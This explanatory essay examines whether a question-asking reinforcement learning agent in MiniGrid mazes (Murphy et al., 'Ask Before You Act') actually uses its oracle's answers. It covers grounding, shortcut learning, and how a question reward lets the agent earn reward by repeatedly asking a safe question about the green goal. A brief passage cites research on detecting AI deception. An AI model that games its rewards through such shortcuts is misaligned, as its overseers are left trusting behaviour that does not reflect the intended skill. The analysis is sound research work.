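# Do Reinforcement Learning Agents Use the Answers to Their Questions? Language Grounding and Shortcuts in Agents That Ask

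## An agent that kept asking about the green goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number that measures how well it has done, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. Most agents have to work out their surroundings from what they observe and from the effects of their own actions. Some can also put a question in words to a source that has the answer, such as a person, a language model, or a program with access to the whole situation, and then choose an action after receiving the reply. For example, a household robot told to fetch "the cup" from a kitchen with four cups could ask which one is meant.

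Agents that can ask questions often score better than agents that cannot, but the answers may not be the reason. An agent that can ask usually also has extra components, and often receives extra rewards during training. Either might explain the better score.

Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Before You Act*, ran into this difficulty with a very simple agent that had to reach a green goal square in a small computer maze. Before every move, it wrote a yes-or-no question and sent it to an oracle, a program that sees the whole maze and replies truthfully. In some attempts the exchange made sense, as when the agent asked "green goal is south?", received the answer "true" and turned south. In others it moved as though it had received no answer. Most of its questions were about the green goal. Yet in larger, unfamiliar mazes, this agent scored more than three times as high as a similar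 agent that could not ask questions.

### Learning from reward

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent holds an internal state, a summary of what it has taken in so far. Its policy is the rule that turns that state into an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, sends back an observation, and the agent uses it to update its internal state before acting again. A policy need not pick the same action every time. In Murphy and colleagues' agent, the policy assigns a probability to each available action and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a single odd move is weak evidence of anything.

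An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds or runs out of time. The environment pays out reward along the way or, as in these mazes, only at the end. To judge a choice in the middle of an episode, the training procedure adds up the rewards that came after it and counts later ones for less. This sum is the return:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1}\, r_k$$

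Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Murphy and colleagues set to 0.99. If the only reward is 0.8 on the final step, a choice twenty steps earlier has a return of about 0.66.

Policy gradient methods train a policy directly on such returns. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. After an episode, the method calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the probability of each choice the agent made. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make choices with high returns more probable and choices with poor returns less probable. Murphy and colleagues trained the part of the agent that moves with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can gain by moving the policy far from its previous version.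 They trained the part that asks with a modified version of REINFORCE, a simpler method. With either method, a question becomes more likely when a good episode follows it, even if the reply had nothing to do with the success.

An agent in a maze also cannot see everything. The goal may be behind a wall, and two corners may look identical. Researchers call this partial observability, and the usual remedy is memory. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each step, so information from ten steps ago can still affect the current action. Murphy and colleagues used a standard recurrent design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

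### Two rooms, then four

The mazes come from MiniGrid, an open-source package of small two-dimensional worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each world as a grid of tiles that are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. By default, nothing in these worlds happens by chance once the layout is fixed. The agent's view can cover the whole grid or stop at a certain distance, and the package supplies both an image and a number for the direction the agent faces. Murphy and colleagues gave their agent a partial view. They describe how an image-processing network encodes it, but they do not mention whether the agent also received the direction number. This matters because an agent with no record of which way it faces would have trouble interpreting the word "south".

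The Farama Foundation's *Multi Room*, the documentation page for the mazes in the study, describes a chain of rooms connected by doors, with a green goal square in the last room. Four actions are useful there: turn left, turn right, move forward, and toggle, which opens a door. To go south, the agent has to turn until it faces south and then move forward. The action for picking things up has no use in these mazes, so there is no key to collect, and the doors are presumably just closed, although Murphy and colleagues call them locked.

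Murphy and colleagues trained the agent in two-room mazes with a maximum room size of four until its results levelled off, then moved it to four-room mazes with a maximum room size of five. The software generates a new layout for every episode and varies the colours of the doors, so memorising a sequence of moves would not help. The goal's colour stays the same. *BabyAI* (2018), a paper on a language-learning platform that uses the same package, explains that MiniGrid's goal squares are green by default. The phrase "green goal" therefore fits every maze the agent enters, unlike "red door", which fits only some.

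The task reward, which is the reward for completing the task, is zero if time runs out. If the agent reaches the goal at step $T$ of an allowance of $T_{max}$ steps, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{T}{T_{max}}$$

so an agent that uses half its allowance earns 0.55 and one that arrives at the last moment earns 0.1. Since everything comes at the end, an agent that never stumbles on the goal has nothing to learn from. The Farama Foundation calls the multi-room mazes extremely difficult for reinforcement learning alone, and adds that a curriculum, a gradual increase in the number of rooms, makes them solvable. The step from two rooms to four is a short curriculum of this kind.

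Murphy and colleagues let both agents keep learning during testing in the four-room mazes, with updates after every episode as before. The test scores therefore reflect both how much of the earlier training carried over and how well each agent adapted to these mazes.

### A question before every move

Researchers had already tried to help reinforcement learning agents with language, mostly by supplying the text themselves. One team had an agent read the manual of the strategy game Civilization II while it learned to play; another corrected its agent after each attempt with phrases like "Move closer to the pink block". Murphy and colleagues wanted to avoid text written by people for the task. Their agent has to find out what is worth asking, and the oracle tells it only whether a sentence is true. They also had a more ambitious hypothesis, that having to put its knowledge into words would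 make an agent generalise better. But an agent with more information tends to do better anyway, and the experiment has no condition that separates this effect from that of language, such as an agent that receives the same facts without words.

A small grammar determines what the agent can ask. Each question names an object, with a colour or without, and then attributes to it either a state ("red door is closed") or a direction from the agent ("green goal is north"). Strictly speaking these are statements, which the oracle checks against the maze. It has four possible replies, and each reaches the agent as a pair of numbers:

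| Reply | When the oracle gives it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| True | The sentence is grammatical, picks out exactly one object in the maze and describes it correctly | 1, 1 |
| False | The sentence is grammatical and picks out exactly one object, but describes it wrongly | 0, 0 |
| Undefined | The sentence is grammatical but does not pick out exactly one object | 0, 1 |
| Syntax error | The sentence breaks the grammar | 1, 0 |

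The oracle can answer questions about the whole maze, so the agent can ask about a goal that is three rooms away. A single reply gives limited information. "False" in response to "green goal is south" leaves the other directions open. "Undefined" in response to a question about a red door means that the maze has either no red door or more than one. During training, the oracle also gave a small question reward, which depended on the question alone, for questions whose answer was true or false, and a penalty for broken grammar. In the test mazes, only the penalty remained.

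The question policy, the part of the agent that chooses what to ask, is a small language model. It builds a sentence one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the words before it, the agent's current view and its memory. Murphy and colleagues first trained it on every sentence the grammar allows, so it could already produce well-formed questions when it entered the maze. This training data contained only sentences, so nothing in it connected "south" with a direction or "goal" with a tile. Any link between the words and the world had to come from the training in the two rooms.

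At each time step, an image-processing network encodes the agent's view as a list of numbers. The question policy uses that list and the memory of earlier steps to produce a question, and the oracle replies with its two-number code. The action policy, which chooses the agent's next move, then receives the encoded view, the memory, the average of the numerical representations of the question's words, the final internal state of the network that wrote the question, and the oracle's code. It computes a probability for each action and samples one according to those probabilities. The agent then adds the view, question, answer and action to its memory.

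An answer can change the agent's next move, or it can enter the memory and change a move much later. The action policy also has access to the question and to the state of the network that composed it, so a move could depend on what the agent asked without depending on what the oracle replied.

### The scores

The baseline agent has the same kind of image-processing network and memory and learns by PPO, but has no component for asking questions. Murphy and colleagues searched for good training settings for each agent separately, which guards against the baseline losing only because of poor tuning. They report averages over seven seeds, the numbers that fix each run's random choices.

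In the two-room training mazes, the asking agent earned an average reward of 0.803 and the baseline 0.737. In the four-room test mazes, the asking agent earned 0.711 and the baseline 0.202. Under the reward formula, an agent that always reached the goal would average 0.803 if it used about 22 per cent of its allowed steps, and 0.711 if it used about 32 per cent. The baseline almost certainly failed most of the time in the test mazes. If its successful episodes earned around 0.7 each, it succeeded in fewer than three in ten episodes.

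The spread between seeds affects how these numbers should be read. The asking agent's standard deviation was 0.011 in training and 0.135 in testing, while the baseline's was 0.114 and 0.239. There were only seven runs, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent puts the training gap at about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The test gap is nearly five standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation for that. The baseline's standard deviation in testing exceeds its average even though no score can fall below zero, which suggests that it did reasonably well on a few seeds and failed almost completely on several. The asking agent's advantage may therefore come as much from avoiding near-total failure as from finding shorter routes.

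The finding that the asking agent did better in the larger mazes therefore seems fairly secure for this one pair of environments. The reason is less clear, because the baseline lacks not only the answers but also the language model with its head start on the grammar, the additional inputs to the action policy, and the question rewards that helped shape the shared networks during training. Murphy and colleagues attribute the gain to the question-asking module "in concert with the Oracle's answers", but the comparison with the baseline doesn't show how much each contributed. They made one attempt to find out, by replacing the true answers with random ones in the test mazes. The asking agent's score fell but stayed well above the baseline's.

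### What the agent asked and what it did next

Murphy and colleagues also read the dialogues and found that most of the agent's questions referred to the green goal. They consider this unsurprising. Asking about objects that are not in the maze doesn't help the agent earn reward, and the goal is the only object in every maze, so an agent that learns from reward will drift towards asking about it. For this reason, they "question whether this behaviour is a result of the language grounding". Grounding here means that the agent's words have the right connection to things in its world. The habit of asking about the goal would look the same whether the agent had learned what a goal is or only which two words are always safe to use.

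Asking mostly about the goal may be sensible, since the agent has to reach it and its direction is probably the most useful single fact the oracle can supply. A person in the same maze might ask about little else, but would sometimes ask about the doors, since they lead out of the rooms, and would stop asking about the goal once it was in plain view. Murphy and colleagues do not report whether the agent's questions changed in such circumstances.

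In some episodes the agent's moves clearly matched the answers, as when it heard that the goal was to the south and turned south. At other times Murphy and colleagues could find no significant connection between what the agent had asked and what it did next. They point out that the agent's memory makes these cases hard to interpret. The agent may have disregarded the answer, or it may have stored the answer and acted on it some steps later, and the dialogue looks the same either way. They lean towards the second explanation because of the scores, which in their view "seem to indicate that the information is being used at some point".

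*Ask Before You Act* supports these observations only with a few pictures of the agent in the test mazes and phrases such as "the majority" and "in some instances". It gives no count of how many questions concerned the goal or how many moves fitted the answer before them. The agent can usefully do only four things, so it will often do the sensible one by chance. Without those counts, we can't tell whether the sensible episodes were more frequent than chance would produce.

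The paper's abstract is more confident than its conclusion. In the abstract, Murphy and colleagues present an agent that has grounded its language in its environment and can ask "new, relevant questions" in an unfamiliar place. In the conclusion, they call the quantitative results promising but the qualitative ones "inconclusive", and they mention both the fixation on the green goal and the moves that did not correspond to the dialogue. The conclusion fits the evidence better. They suggest using test environments that do not all share the same object, and adding something to the training that would tie moves more closely to questions. They had tried this addition but dropped it because it required too much computation.

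Murphy and colleagues, four authors at University College London, ran a small study on two sizes of one type of maze. They believed it was the first in which an agent learned to solve a task and to ask questions about its environment at the same time. That same year, in *Asking for Knowledge (AFK)*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built a grid world and a text game in which agents query an outside source of knowledge in words, and noted that few existing environments allowed this. Murphy and colleagues made their code public, so anyone could repeat the experiment with more seeds and a proper tally of questions and moves, but no one appears to have published a replication or a direct follow-up. Their findings about the green goal are therefore careful observations from one laboratory, more useful as a clear example of a problem than as a measurement of how common it is.

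### What a readable dialogue explains

The problem matters beyond mazes because people hope that agents that talk will be able to explain their behaviour. The inner workings of a neural network are long lists of numbers, and interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms why such systems behave as they do, has to work hard to find meaning in them. A dialogue with an oracle seems to provide an explanation without that work, in words anyone can read. The agent asked where the goal was, learned that it was to the south, and turned south.

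The explanation holds only if the reply had some effect on the turn. Suppose two agents have the same question policy, but one agent's action policy makes full use of the oracle's two-number code and the other's multiplies both numbers by zero. The second agent relies on its view of the room and on habits from training. Whenever those happen to favour a turn to the south, its transcript will look as sensible as the first agent's. A reader who takes the dialogue as the reason for the move will then be right only about the first agent, and will have no way to notice the difference. Readers can also make the opposite error, because when an agent stores an answer in memory and uses it eight steps later, the transcript looks as if the agent ignored the answer.

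A more recent experiment shows that an agent can ask for advice often and almost never change its actions as a result. In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) took agents already trained with PPO on a MiniGrid maze or a card-prediction game and let each one consult a small language model whenever it was uncertain what to do. If the model proposed a valid action, that action replaced the agent's own. The original prompt contained little beyond the agent's current narrow view and the action it was already inclined to take. With that prompt, the model's proposal differed from the agent's choice on between 0 and 1 per cent of steps, even though the agent in the card game consulted the model on 60 per cent of steps or more.

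Monteiro and colleagues blame the prompt, and they have a good case. When they added a partly revealed map, the positions the agent had visited, its past actions and a little room for the model to reason, the model's advice began to differ from the agent's choice on 1 to 2 per cent of steps in the mazes and 5 to 6 per cent in the card game. With the smaller of the two models they tried, the agent succeeded in a four-room maze 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent on its own. They suggest that advice confirming the agent's choice can also contribute to such gains, but it is hard to see how, since the agent would have taken the same action anyway. The improvement must come from the few moves that changed, or partly from chance, since each score rests on 100 episodes. If it does come from those few moves, an agent's questions may be useful even when the answers leave many of its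 moves unchanged.

Their prompt also had the model end its output with a short line of justification. Monteiro and colleagues call that line "a gloss on the decision" and decline to treat it as evidence of how the model reached its decision. The same caution applies to the dialogues in *Ask Before You Act*, but the older study is harder to interpret. In the 2026 design, the agent chooses an action before it consults anyone, and a fixed rule then swaps in the model's proposal, so we can count the moves that the advice changed. In Murphy and colleagues' agent, the oracle's reply enters the action policy together with the view, the memory and the question, and the policy produces a single move. The record doesn't show what move the agent would have made after a different reply.

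## What counts as using an answer

To find out what the agent would have done after a different reply, we would have to put it back in the same situation and change only the reply. Suppose it asked "green goal is south?", received "true" and turned south. We would then restore the same maze, view, memory and question, but have the oracle reply "false". If the agent is exactly as likely to turn south as before, and its later actions don't change either, the answer did not affect the turn.

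People can mean several things when they say that an agent uses language. This comparison settles the question for only one of those meanings, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Five claims about an agent that asks

The weakest claim is that the agent asks well-formed questions. Murphy and colleagues' agent could do that before it ever entered a maze.

It is a better sign if the answers to an agent's questions would help it, but this doesn't show that the agent uses them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes information as valuable to a decision-maker who could do better with it than without it. A pilot whose altimeter has broken would still gain from knowing the altitude. Similarly, the direction of a hidden goal is worth knowing whether or not the agent acts on the reply. A list of good questions is therefore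 evidence about the question policy but not about the action policy.

The agent might also benefit merely from having a dialogue. The machinery for a dialogue adds capacity to a network, and Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that this capacity can help an agent learn even if no communication takes place. They also describe agents that passed information to each other through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever the messages contained. The maze agent can't do this because it asks exactly one question per move. But its action policy receives the question and the internal state of the network that wrote it, so composing a question could provide useful intermediate computation even if no reply came.

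The other two claims concern the answer. The first is answer use, which means that the agent's present or later behaviour would have been different had the answer been different, all else equal. The second is grounding, which also requires the behaviour to change in a way that fits what the words mean. An agent that turns left after every "true" and right after every "false", no matter what it asked, uses the answers without grounding, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what they mean.

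### Changing only the reply

Write $o$ for the agent's encoded view, $h$ for its memory, $q$ for its question together with the state of the network that wrote it, and $\eta$ for the reply. The action policy assigns each move $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid o, h, q, \eta)$. The immediate effect of receiving $\eta$ rather than $\eta'$ is the distance between two such distributions:

$$D_{\text{now}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a} \left| \pi(a \mid o,h,q,\eta) - \pi(a \mid o,h,q,\eta') \right|$$

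The agent samples its moves, so we have to compare probabilities rather than single moves. If the agent turns right with probability 0.7 and moves forward with probability 0.3 after "true", and these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 after "false", the distance between the two distributions is 0.5. This means the other reply would have led to a different move in at least half of such moments.

An answer can also take effect later, so the full definition compares whole sequences of moves $\tau$, from the current move to the end of the episode:

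$$D_{\text{later}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\tau} \left| P(\tau \mid s,o,h,q,do(\eta)) - P(\tau \mid s,o,h,q,do(\eta')) \right|$$

Here $s$ is the maze, which stays the same, and $do(\eta)$ means that an experimenter sets this one reply by hand and leaves the oracle's later replies truthful. The agent uses the answer if $D_{\text{later}}$ is above zero for some pair of replies. Since the sequence includes the current move, $D_{\text{later}}$ is never smaller than $D_{\text{now}}$.

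The question and the maze together determine an honest oracle's answer, as Murphy and colleagues point out. The answer therefore never varies on its own, and the experimenter has to intervene. One way is to overwrite the oracle's code. Another is to move the goal to a different place outside the agent's view, which changes the truthful answer but nothing the agent can see. Moving the goal avoids giving the agent contradictory information, but the two mazes now differ, and once the agent reaches the altered part, its behaviour may change for that reason alone.

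Carey and colleagues use the same kind of comparison, holding all background randomness fixed, to define a response incentive. A variable has one if every optimal policy would respond to a change in it. Answer use instead describes the trained agent, which may ignore a reply that any optimal agent would act on, or react to a worthless one. The term "positive listening" is closer to answer use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use it for messages that change what their receiver does. They compare behaviour after a message with behaviour after a string of zeros. In the maze agent's code, two zeros already mean "false", so it is better to compare the real replies with each other.

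Under any of these definitions, almost every network that takes a reply as input will show some tiny effect. The size of the effect and the number of situations in which it appears therefore matter more than whether it is exactly zero.

### What the words call for

The term "grounding" comes from an older debate about computers and meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He compared the machine to someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese and never to anything in the world. He proposed tying the basic symbols to the senses, so that the word "horse" would depend on a learned detector for the features that distinguish horses from other things.

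In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five ways researchers have since used the word "grounding", including links between words and sensory images, links between words and other words, and the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation. They argue that reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, underlies the rest. In the philosophical theories they draw on, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and past learning or selection has given the state the function of carrying it. The history matters because it allows the state to misrepresent the thing.

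The maze agent is in a better position than the dictionary reader, since the oracle's replies carry information about the maze. But the oracle is the program that connects "south" with a direction. The agent could send the sentence the way a person presses an unlabelled button, and learn how to act on the reply, without needing the meaning that the sentence has for the oracle and for us.

An agent's behaviour shows grounding only if it follows a pattern across questions and replies. After the agent asks "green goal is south", the reply "true" should make a route to the south more likely, and "false" should make it less likely. The same should hold for "green goal is north" and routes to the north. We have to look at routes and not only at the next turn, because the correct turn depends on which way the agent faces, and the only way to a southern goal may be through a door on the north side.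 The pattern should also extend to new situations, so an agent that learned "west" from questions about the goal should be able to use the word when it asks about a door.

Lazaridou and Baroni describe a failure of this kind in their survey. Researchers trained two agents to play a game in which one sends a symbol and the other uses it to pick the right photograph out of two. When the researchers replaced the photographs with patches of random noise, the agents did nearly as well as before. The receiver was using the messages, but the messages can't have been names for dogs or cars. They probably encoded some shallow visual comparison between the two images.

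### Shortcuts

An agent that doesn't rely on the answers must rely on something else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze using excellent colour vision. When the experimenters controlled for smell, they found that the rats had been smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the network learned to classify by position rather than shape.

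"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. For agents that ask questions, it is more useful to define a shortcut as a rule that earns high reward in training without relying on the information the designer meant the agent to use. The rule "follow the wall and open every door", for example, could earn reward in a two-room maze without any answers, and it would also work in a four-room maze. A good score in unfamiliar mazes therefore can't rule out this kind of shortcut, although it would rule out one that depends on the details of the training mazes.

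Whether wall-following counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer wanted. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Murphy and colleagues wanted an agent that reaches the goal with the help of its questions. If they had cared only about reaching the goal, wall-following would have been a good solution.

### Hard cases

An agent that always asks "green goal is south?" and acts on every reply uses the answers as fully as its question permits, but it may not need the words. "True" always means that the goal is to the south, so a buzzer that sounded whenever that was the case would work just as well. If the agent varies the direction it asks about, it has to combine the direction word with the reply, and we can test whether it does so correctly. That test still wouldn't show whether the agent understands "goal", because it never asks about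 anything else.

An agent that asks varied, well-timed questions but moves the same way whatever the oracle replies is not using the answers. Its questions may still track its surroundings, because the question policy works from the agent's view and memory, so we could learn something about what the agent has registered by reading them. Lowe and colleagues use the term "positive signalling" for messages that are statistically related to what their sender sees or does, and an agent can show it while ignoring every reply.

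An agent that treats "true" and "false" as arbitrary codes can still count as using the answers, because the codes are arbitrary. If Murphy and colleagues had swapped the number pairs for the two replies before training, the agent could have learned the task just as well. Grounding depends on whether the agent combines the code properly with the words of the question, and good scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence that it does. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained a reinforcement learning agent on twelve text adventure games, then trained it again with every description and command replaced by a fixed random code. It earned on average 21 per cent of the available points with readable text and 25 per cent with random codes, and did worse with the codes in only one game, *Zork I*. The agent had been telling situations apart and memorising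 which commands earned points in each, which it could do as well with meaningless labels as with sentences.

Yao and colleagues found a benefit from meaning when they moved their agents to a related game, *Zork III*, keeping what each had learned about representing text in *Zork I* and retraining the rest. The agent with random codes scored about 0.3 points, and the ordinary text-reading agent scored even lower, so having read real words in the first game didn't help it in the second. A third agent, which had extra training to recover the wording of its commands from its internal representations, scored around 1. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) reported something similar in the language models of the time, which learned a reasoning task as fast from many irrelevant or misleading instructions as from good ones.

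Because the maze oracle has four possible replies, an agent could ignore the difference between "true" and "false" and act only on "undefined". If it asks a grammatical question about whether the red door is closed, any reply other than "undefined" means that the maze contains exactly one red door, which may be useful to know. Yao and colleagues observe that text games leak information in much the same way, since "unlock box" appears on the list of valid commands only if there is a locked box. An agent that acts only on "undefined" uses answers, but crudely. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a way to measure how crudely, by counting how many other messages would have changed the receiver's action. After "undefined", any of the other three replies would have changed what this agent did. After "true", only "undefined"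 would have. An agent that responded differently to all four replies would score three every time.

At best, such an agent is grounded in half the sentence, because it responds to whether "red door" picks out exactly one object and ignores the information about the door. An agent that asks only about the green goal can't work this way, because every maze has exactly one green goal and the answer would never be "undefined".

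The definition may seem unfair to an agent that asks about something it can already see. Suppose the goal is in plain view to the south and the oracle replies "false". An agent that trusts its view will sensibly go south anyway, so it does not use the answer. Carey and colleagues' criterion gives the same result for optimal policies, since under it there is no incentive to respond to an observation that adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other observations supply. Not using an answer therefore counts against an agent only when its view and memory don't settle the question.

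In the last case, which troubled Murphy and colleagues, an agent stores the reply and acts on it ten steps later. $D_{\text{now}}$ is zero and $D_{\text{later}}$ is not, so the agent does use the answer. In their design, we could separate the two effects by giving "true" to the action policy and "false" to the memory. Any later change in behaviour would then have come through memory. Showing that the stored numbers change with the reply would not establish that the agent uses the answer, since it may record the answer and never act on it.

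### Fixation and unused answers

Fixation means asking about the same object again and again, whatever the situation. The first two hard cases show that it has no fixed relation to answer use, and all four combinations are possible:

| | The replies change what the agent does | The replies change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **It asks about one object, whatever the situation** | It asks about the goal at every step and steers by the replies | It repeats a safe question and finds the goal by following walls |
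| **Its questions vary with the situation** | It asks about a door, then about the goal, and acts on both replies | It asks apt questions and moves as it would have moved anyway |

To place an agent in a row, we have to record its questions in different situations, such as before and after the goal comes into view, and not just measure what share of them are about the goal. To place it in a column, we have to change the replies and watch what the agent does. This experiment can't show whether the questions were repetitive.

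Judging by Murphy and colleagues' impression of the dialogues, their agent belongs in the top row. Its score dropped when the oracle answered at random, which suggests that it also belongs at least partly in the left-hand column. It may belong there only partly because an agent can use answers on some steps and not on others. The two problems also need separate remedies. Murphy and colleagues recommend that future tests use mazes with no object in common, but an agent might ask more varied questions in such mazes and still ignore every reply.

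### The objection from real understanding

If John Searle's Chinese Room argument is right, an agent could pass every test described above and still have no idea what south is. In this thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols and produces replies that a Chinese speaker would find flawless. Searle concluded that neither the person nor a computer running the same rules understands Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on this view, adding cameras and microphones would make no difference. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) raises the same concern about current systems, whose output may look apt because observers project a meaning onto it.

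Even granting that, we can still explain why the agent turned south and predict what it would do if the oracle made a mistake, which is what we wanted to know. Research on deception by AI systems has treated belief similarly. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds that if the agent behaves the same in both cases, we can't tell from its behaviour what it believes. This suggests a demanding test of grounding in the maze. After "green goal is south" and "true", the agent should act as it would if it could see the goal there.

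None of this makes the agent a thinker. Answer use in particular is a modest property, and a thermostat uses temperature in an equivalent way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models achieve reference, but are careful not to claim that these models understand anything. They also discuss a version of a thought experiment in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable and impersonates the people at each end so well that they may never notice. Comparing replies would not distinguish that octopus from a person, and any remaining difference would not help us predict the next message.

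The objection is stronger against the evidence than against the definitions. Grounding includes behaviour in new situations, but an experiment can test only a limited number of them. With a grammar as small as the maze oracle's, an agent might have memorised a suitable response to each pairing of question and reply. A single well-run comparison can show that an agent used an answer, but support for a claim of grounding depends on how wide a range of situations has been tested.

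## What the training rewards pay for

Murphy and colleagues trace the fixation on the green goal to the way they rewarded questions. During training, they write, the agent "is penalised" for asking about objects that are not in the maze, but the rewards they list are slightly different. In a two-room maze with a red door, they work out as follows:

| Question | Reply | Question reward |
|---|---|---|
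| "green goal is south" | True or false | +0.2 |
| "red door is closed" | True or false | +0.2 |
| "blue door is closed" | Undefined | 0 |
| A string of words that breaks the grammar | Syntax error | −0.2 |

An agent that asks about a missing blue door isn't penalized, but it misses out on a reward of 0.2. The distinction would matter if the agent could stay silent, because a penalty would make silence the safest choice. But this agent must ask one question before every move, so only the difference in reward between questions matters, and that difference is 0.2 whether the worse question is penalized or just unrewarded.

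The agent receives the same reward whether the answer is true or false, and whether or not it already knew the answer. An agent that asks "green goal is south" twenty times in a row receives 0.2 each time. The published grammar even appears to accept "green goal is closed", which is false under the oracle's rules but brings the same reward as a question about which way to go.

### The safest question in the maze

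If an object is present in a fraction $p$ of mazes, a question about it earns $0.2p$ on average. The green goal is always present, so a question about it earns the full 0.2. The two-room mazes have a single door, whose colour can vary. Farama Foundation's *Go To Door*, the documentation page for a related MiniGrid environment, lists six door colours: blue, green, grey, purple, red and yellow. If all six are equally likely in the two-room mazes, a question about a red door earns 0.2 in one maze out of six, or about 0.033 on average.

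That average applies to an agent that asks without looking. Once a red door is in view, "red door is closed" earns the reward as reliably as any question about the goal. To use this, the agent would have to learn which word goes with which colour, but the question reward gives it no incentive to, since questions about the goal already earn the maximum. Murphy and colleagues wanted this reward to keep the agent's questions on objects in the maze, but the agent can collect all of it without finding out which objects those are.

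However, the grammar seems to allow a noun without a colour, and in a two-room maze the word "door" refers to exactly one object. Under the published rules, "door is closed" therefore earns 0.2 in every training maze, just like "green goal is south". If the program follows those rules, the question reward can explain why the agent avoided asking about doors of a particular colour, but not why it preferred asking about the goal to asking about "door".

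### How a question gets its credit

The question reward is only one of three terms that shape the question policy. After each episode, the training procedure adjusts the network to increase this quantity for every question the agent asked:

$$\mathcal{L}^q_t = (c_3\, r^q_t + c_4\, G_t)\,\ln \pi^q(q_t) + c_5\, H$$

Here $r^q_t$ is the question reward, $G_t$ is the return (the discounted later task reward), and $\pi^q(q_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the question it asked. $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The published weights are $c_3 = 0.25$, $c_4 = 1$ and $c_5 = 0.2$, so the 0.2 reward for a valid question enters the update as only 0.05.

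That can matter even beside a task reward of about 0.8, because every question in a successful episode shares in the task reward. $G_t$ can lead the agent to prefer one question to another only if what follows them differs. Under Murphy and colleagues' formula, with 80 steps allowed per training episode, their agent's average score corresponds to reaching the goal in 17 or 18 steps. At that pace, an answer at the start would have to shorten the route by about three steps to add 0.05 to the question's return. One or two answers in an episode might save that much, but it is hard to see how most of the 17 could.

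The question reward is also easier to learn from than the return. It arrives immediately and depends only on the question and the maze. The return depends on every later move, including moves the agent picked at random. If an episode runs out of time, the return is zero for all the questions, so the question reward is the only reward in the update. The question reward also works from the first episode, whereas an answer can't improve the return until the action policy has learned to use it, and the policy can't learn to use answers until the agent asks questions with useful answers.

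In successful episodes, however, noise in the return also obscures the question reward, because the formula adds the two together. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, so that only better-than-usual results make a choice more likely. The published formula for questions has no baseline, so every question asked in a successful episode is reinforced, useful or not, and questions the agent asks often are reinforced more often. For two equally good questions, the effects cancel on average, but in any one run early luck can lead the agent to keep asking one of them. If luck were the main cause of the fixation, different seeds should have settled on different questions, but Murphy and colleagues don't describe the questions for each seed.

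The entropy term is meant to discourage such habits. Murphy and colleagues included it to make the questions more diverse and informative. But entropy measures how unpredictable the question is, and an unpredictable question can have an answer the agent already knows. The agent can also earn much of the entropy bonus while asking only about the goal. If it always begins with "green goal is" and chooses among four directions with equal probability, the entropy of that choice is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which adds 0.28 to the quantity above, more than five times what a valid question adds.

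Taken at face value, these weights don't predict much of a fixation at all. Suppose training reached the best possible balance between reward and entropy, and treat the average question reward $\bar r^q(q)$ and the average return $\bar G(q)$ for each question as fixed. The probability of a question would then be proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{c_3\, \bar r^q(q) + c_4\, \bar G(q)}{c_5}\right)$$

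For two questions with the same effect on the return, one always valid and the other always undefined, the ratio is $e^{0.05/0.2}$, or about 1.3, so the agent would ask the valid question only slightly more often. The same calculation predicts much ungrammatical output, because ungrammatical strings vastly outnumber grammatical ones and are penalized only a little more than undefined questions. Murphy and colleagues mention no such problem. Probably either the entropy term was weaker in practice than the formula implies, for instance because the program averages it over words, or training stopped far short of this balance. The published numbers alone are not enough to establish that the question reward was strong enough to cause the fixation.

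### Is the fixation a shortcut?

One argument is that the question reward explains the agent's fixation on the green goal. The agent gets this reward whenever its question names exactly one object in the maze, even if the answer is useless. The green goal is in every maze, so a question about it always gets the reward. The reward also affects the question policy from the start, before the agent has learned to use any answers. The agent would therefore learn to ask mostly about the green goal even if the answers never changed its moves, so the fixation is not evidence of grounding.

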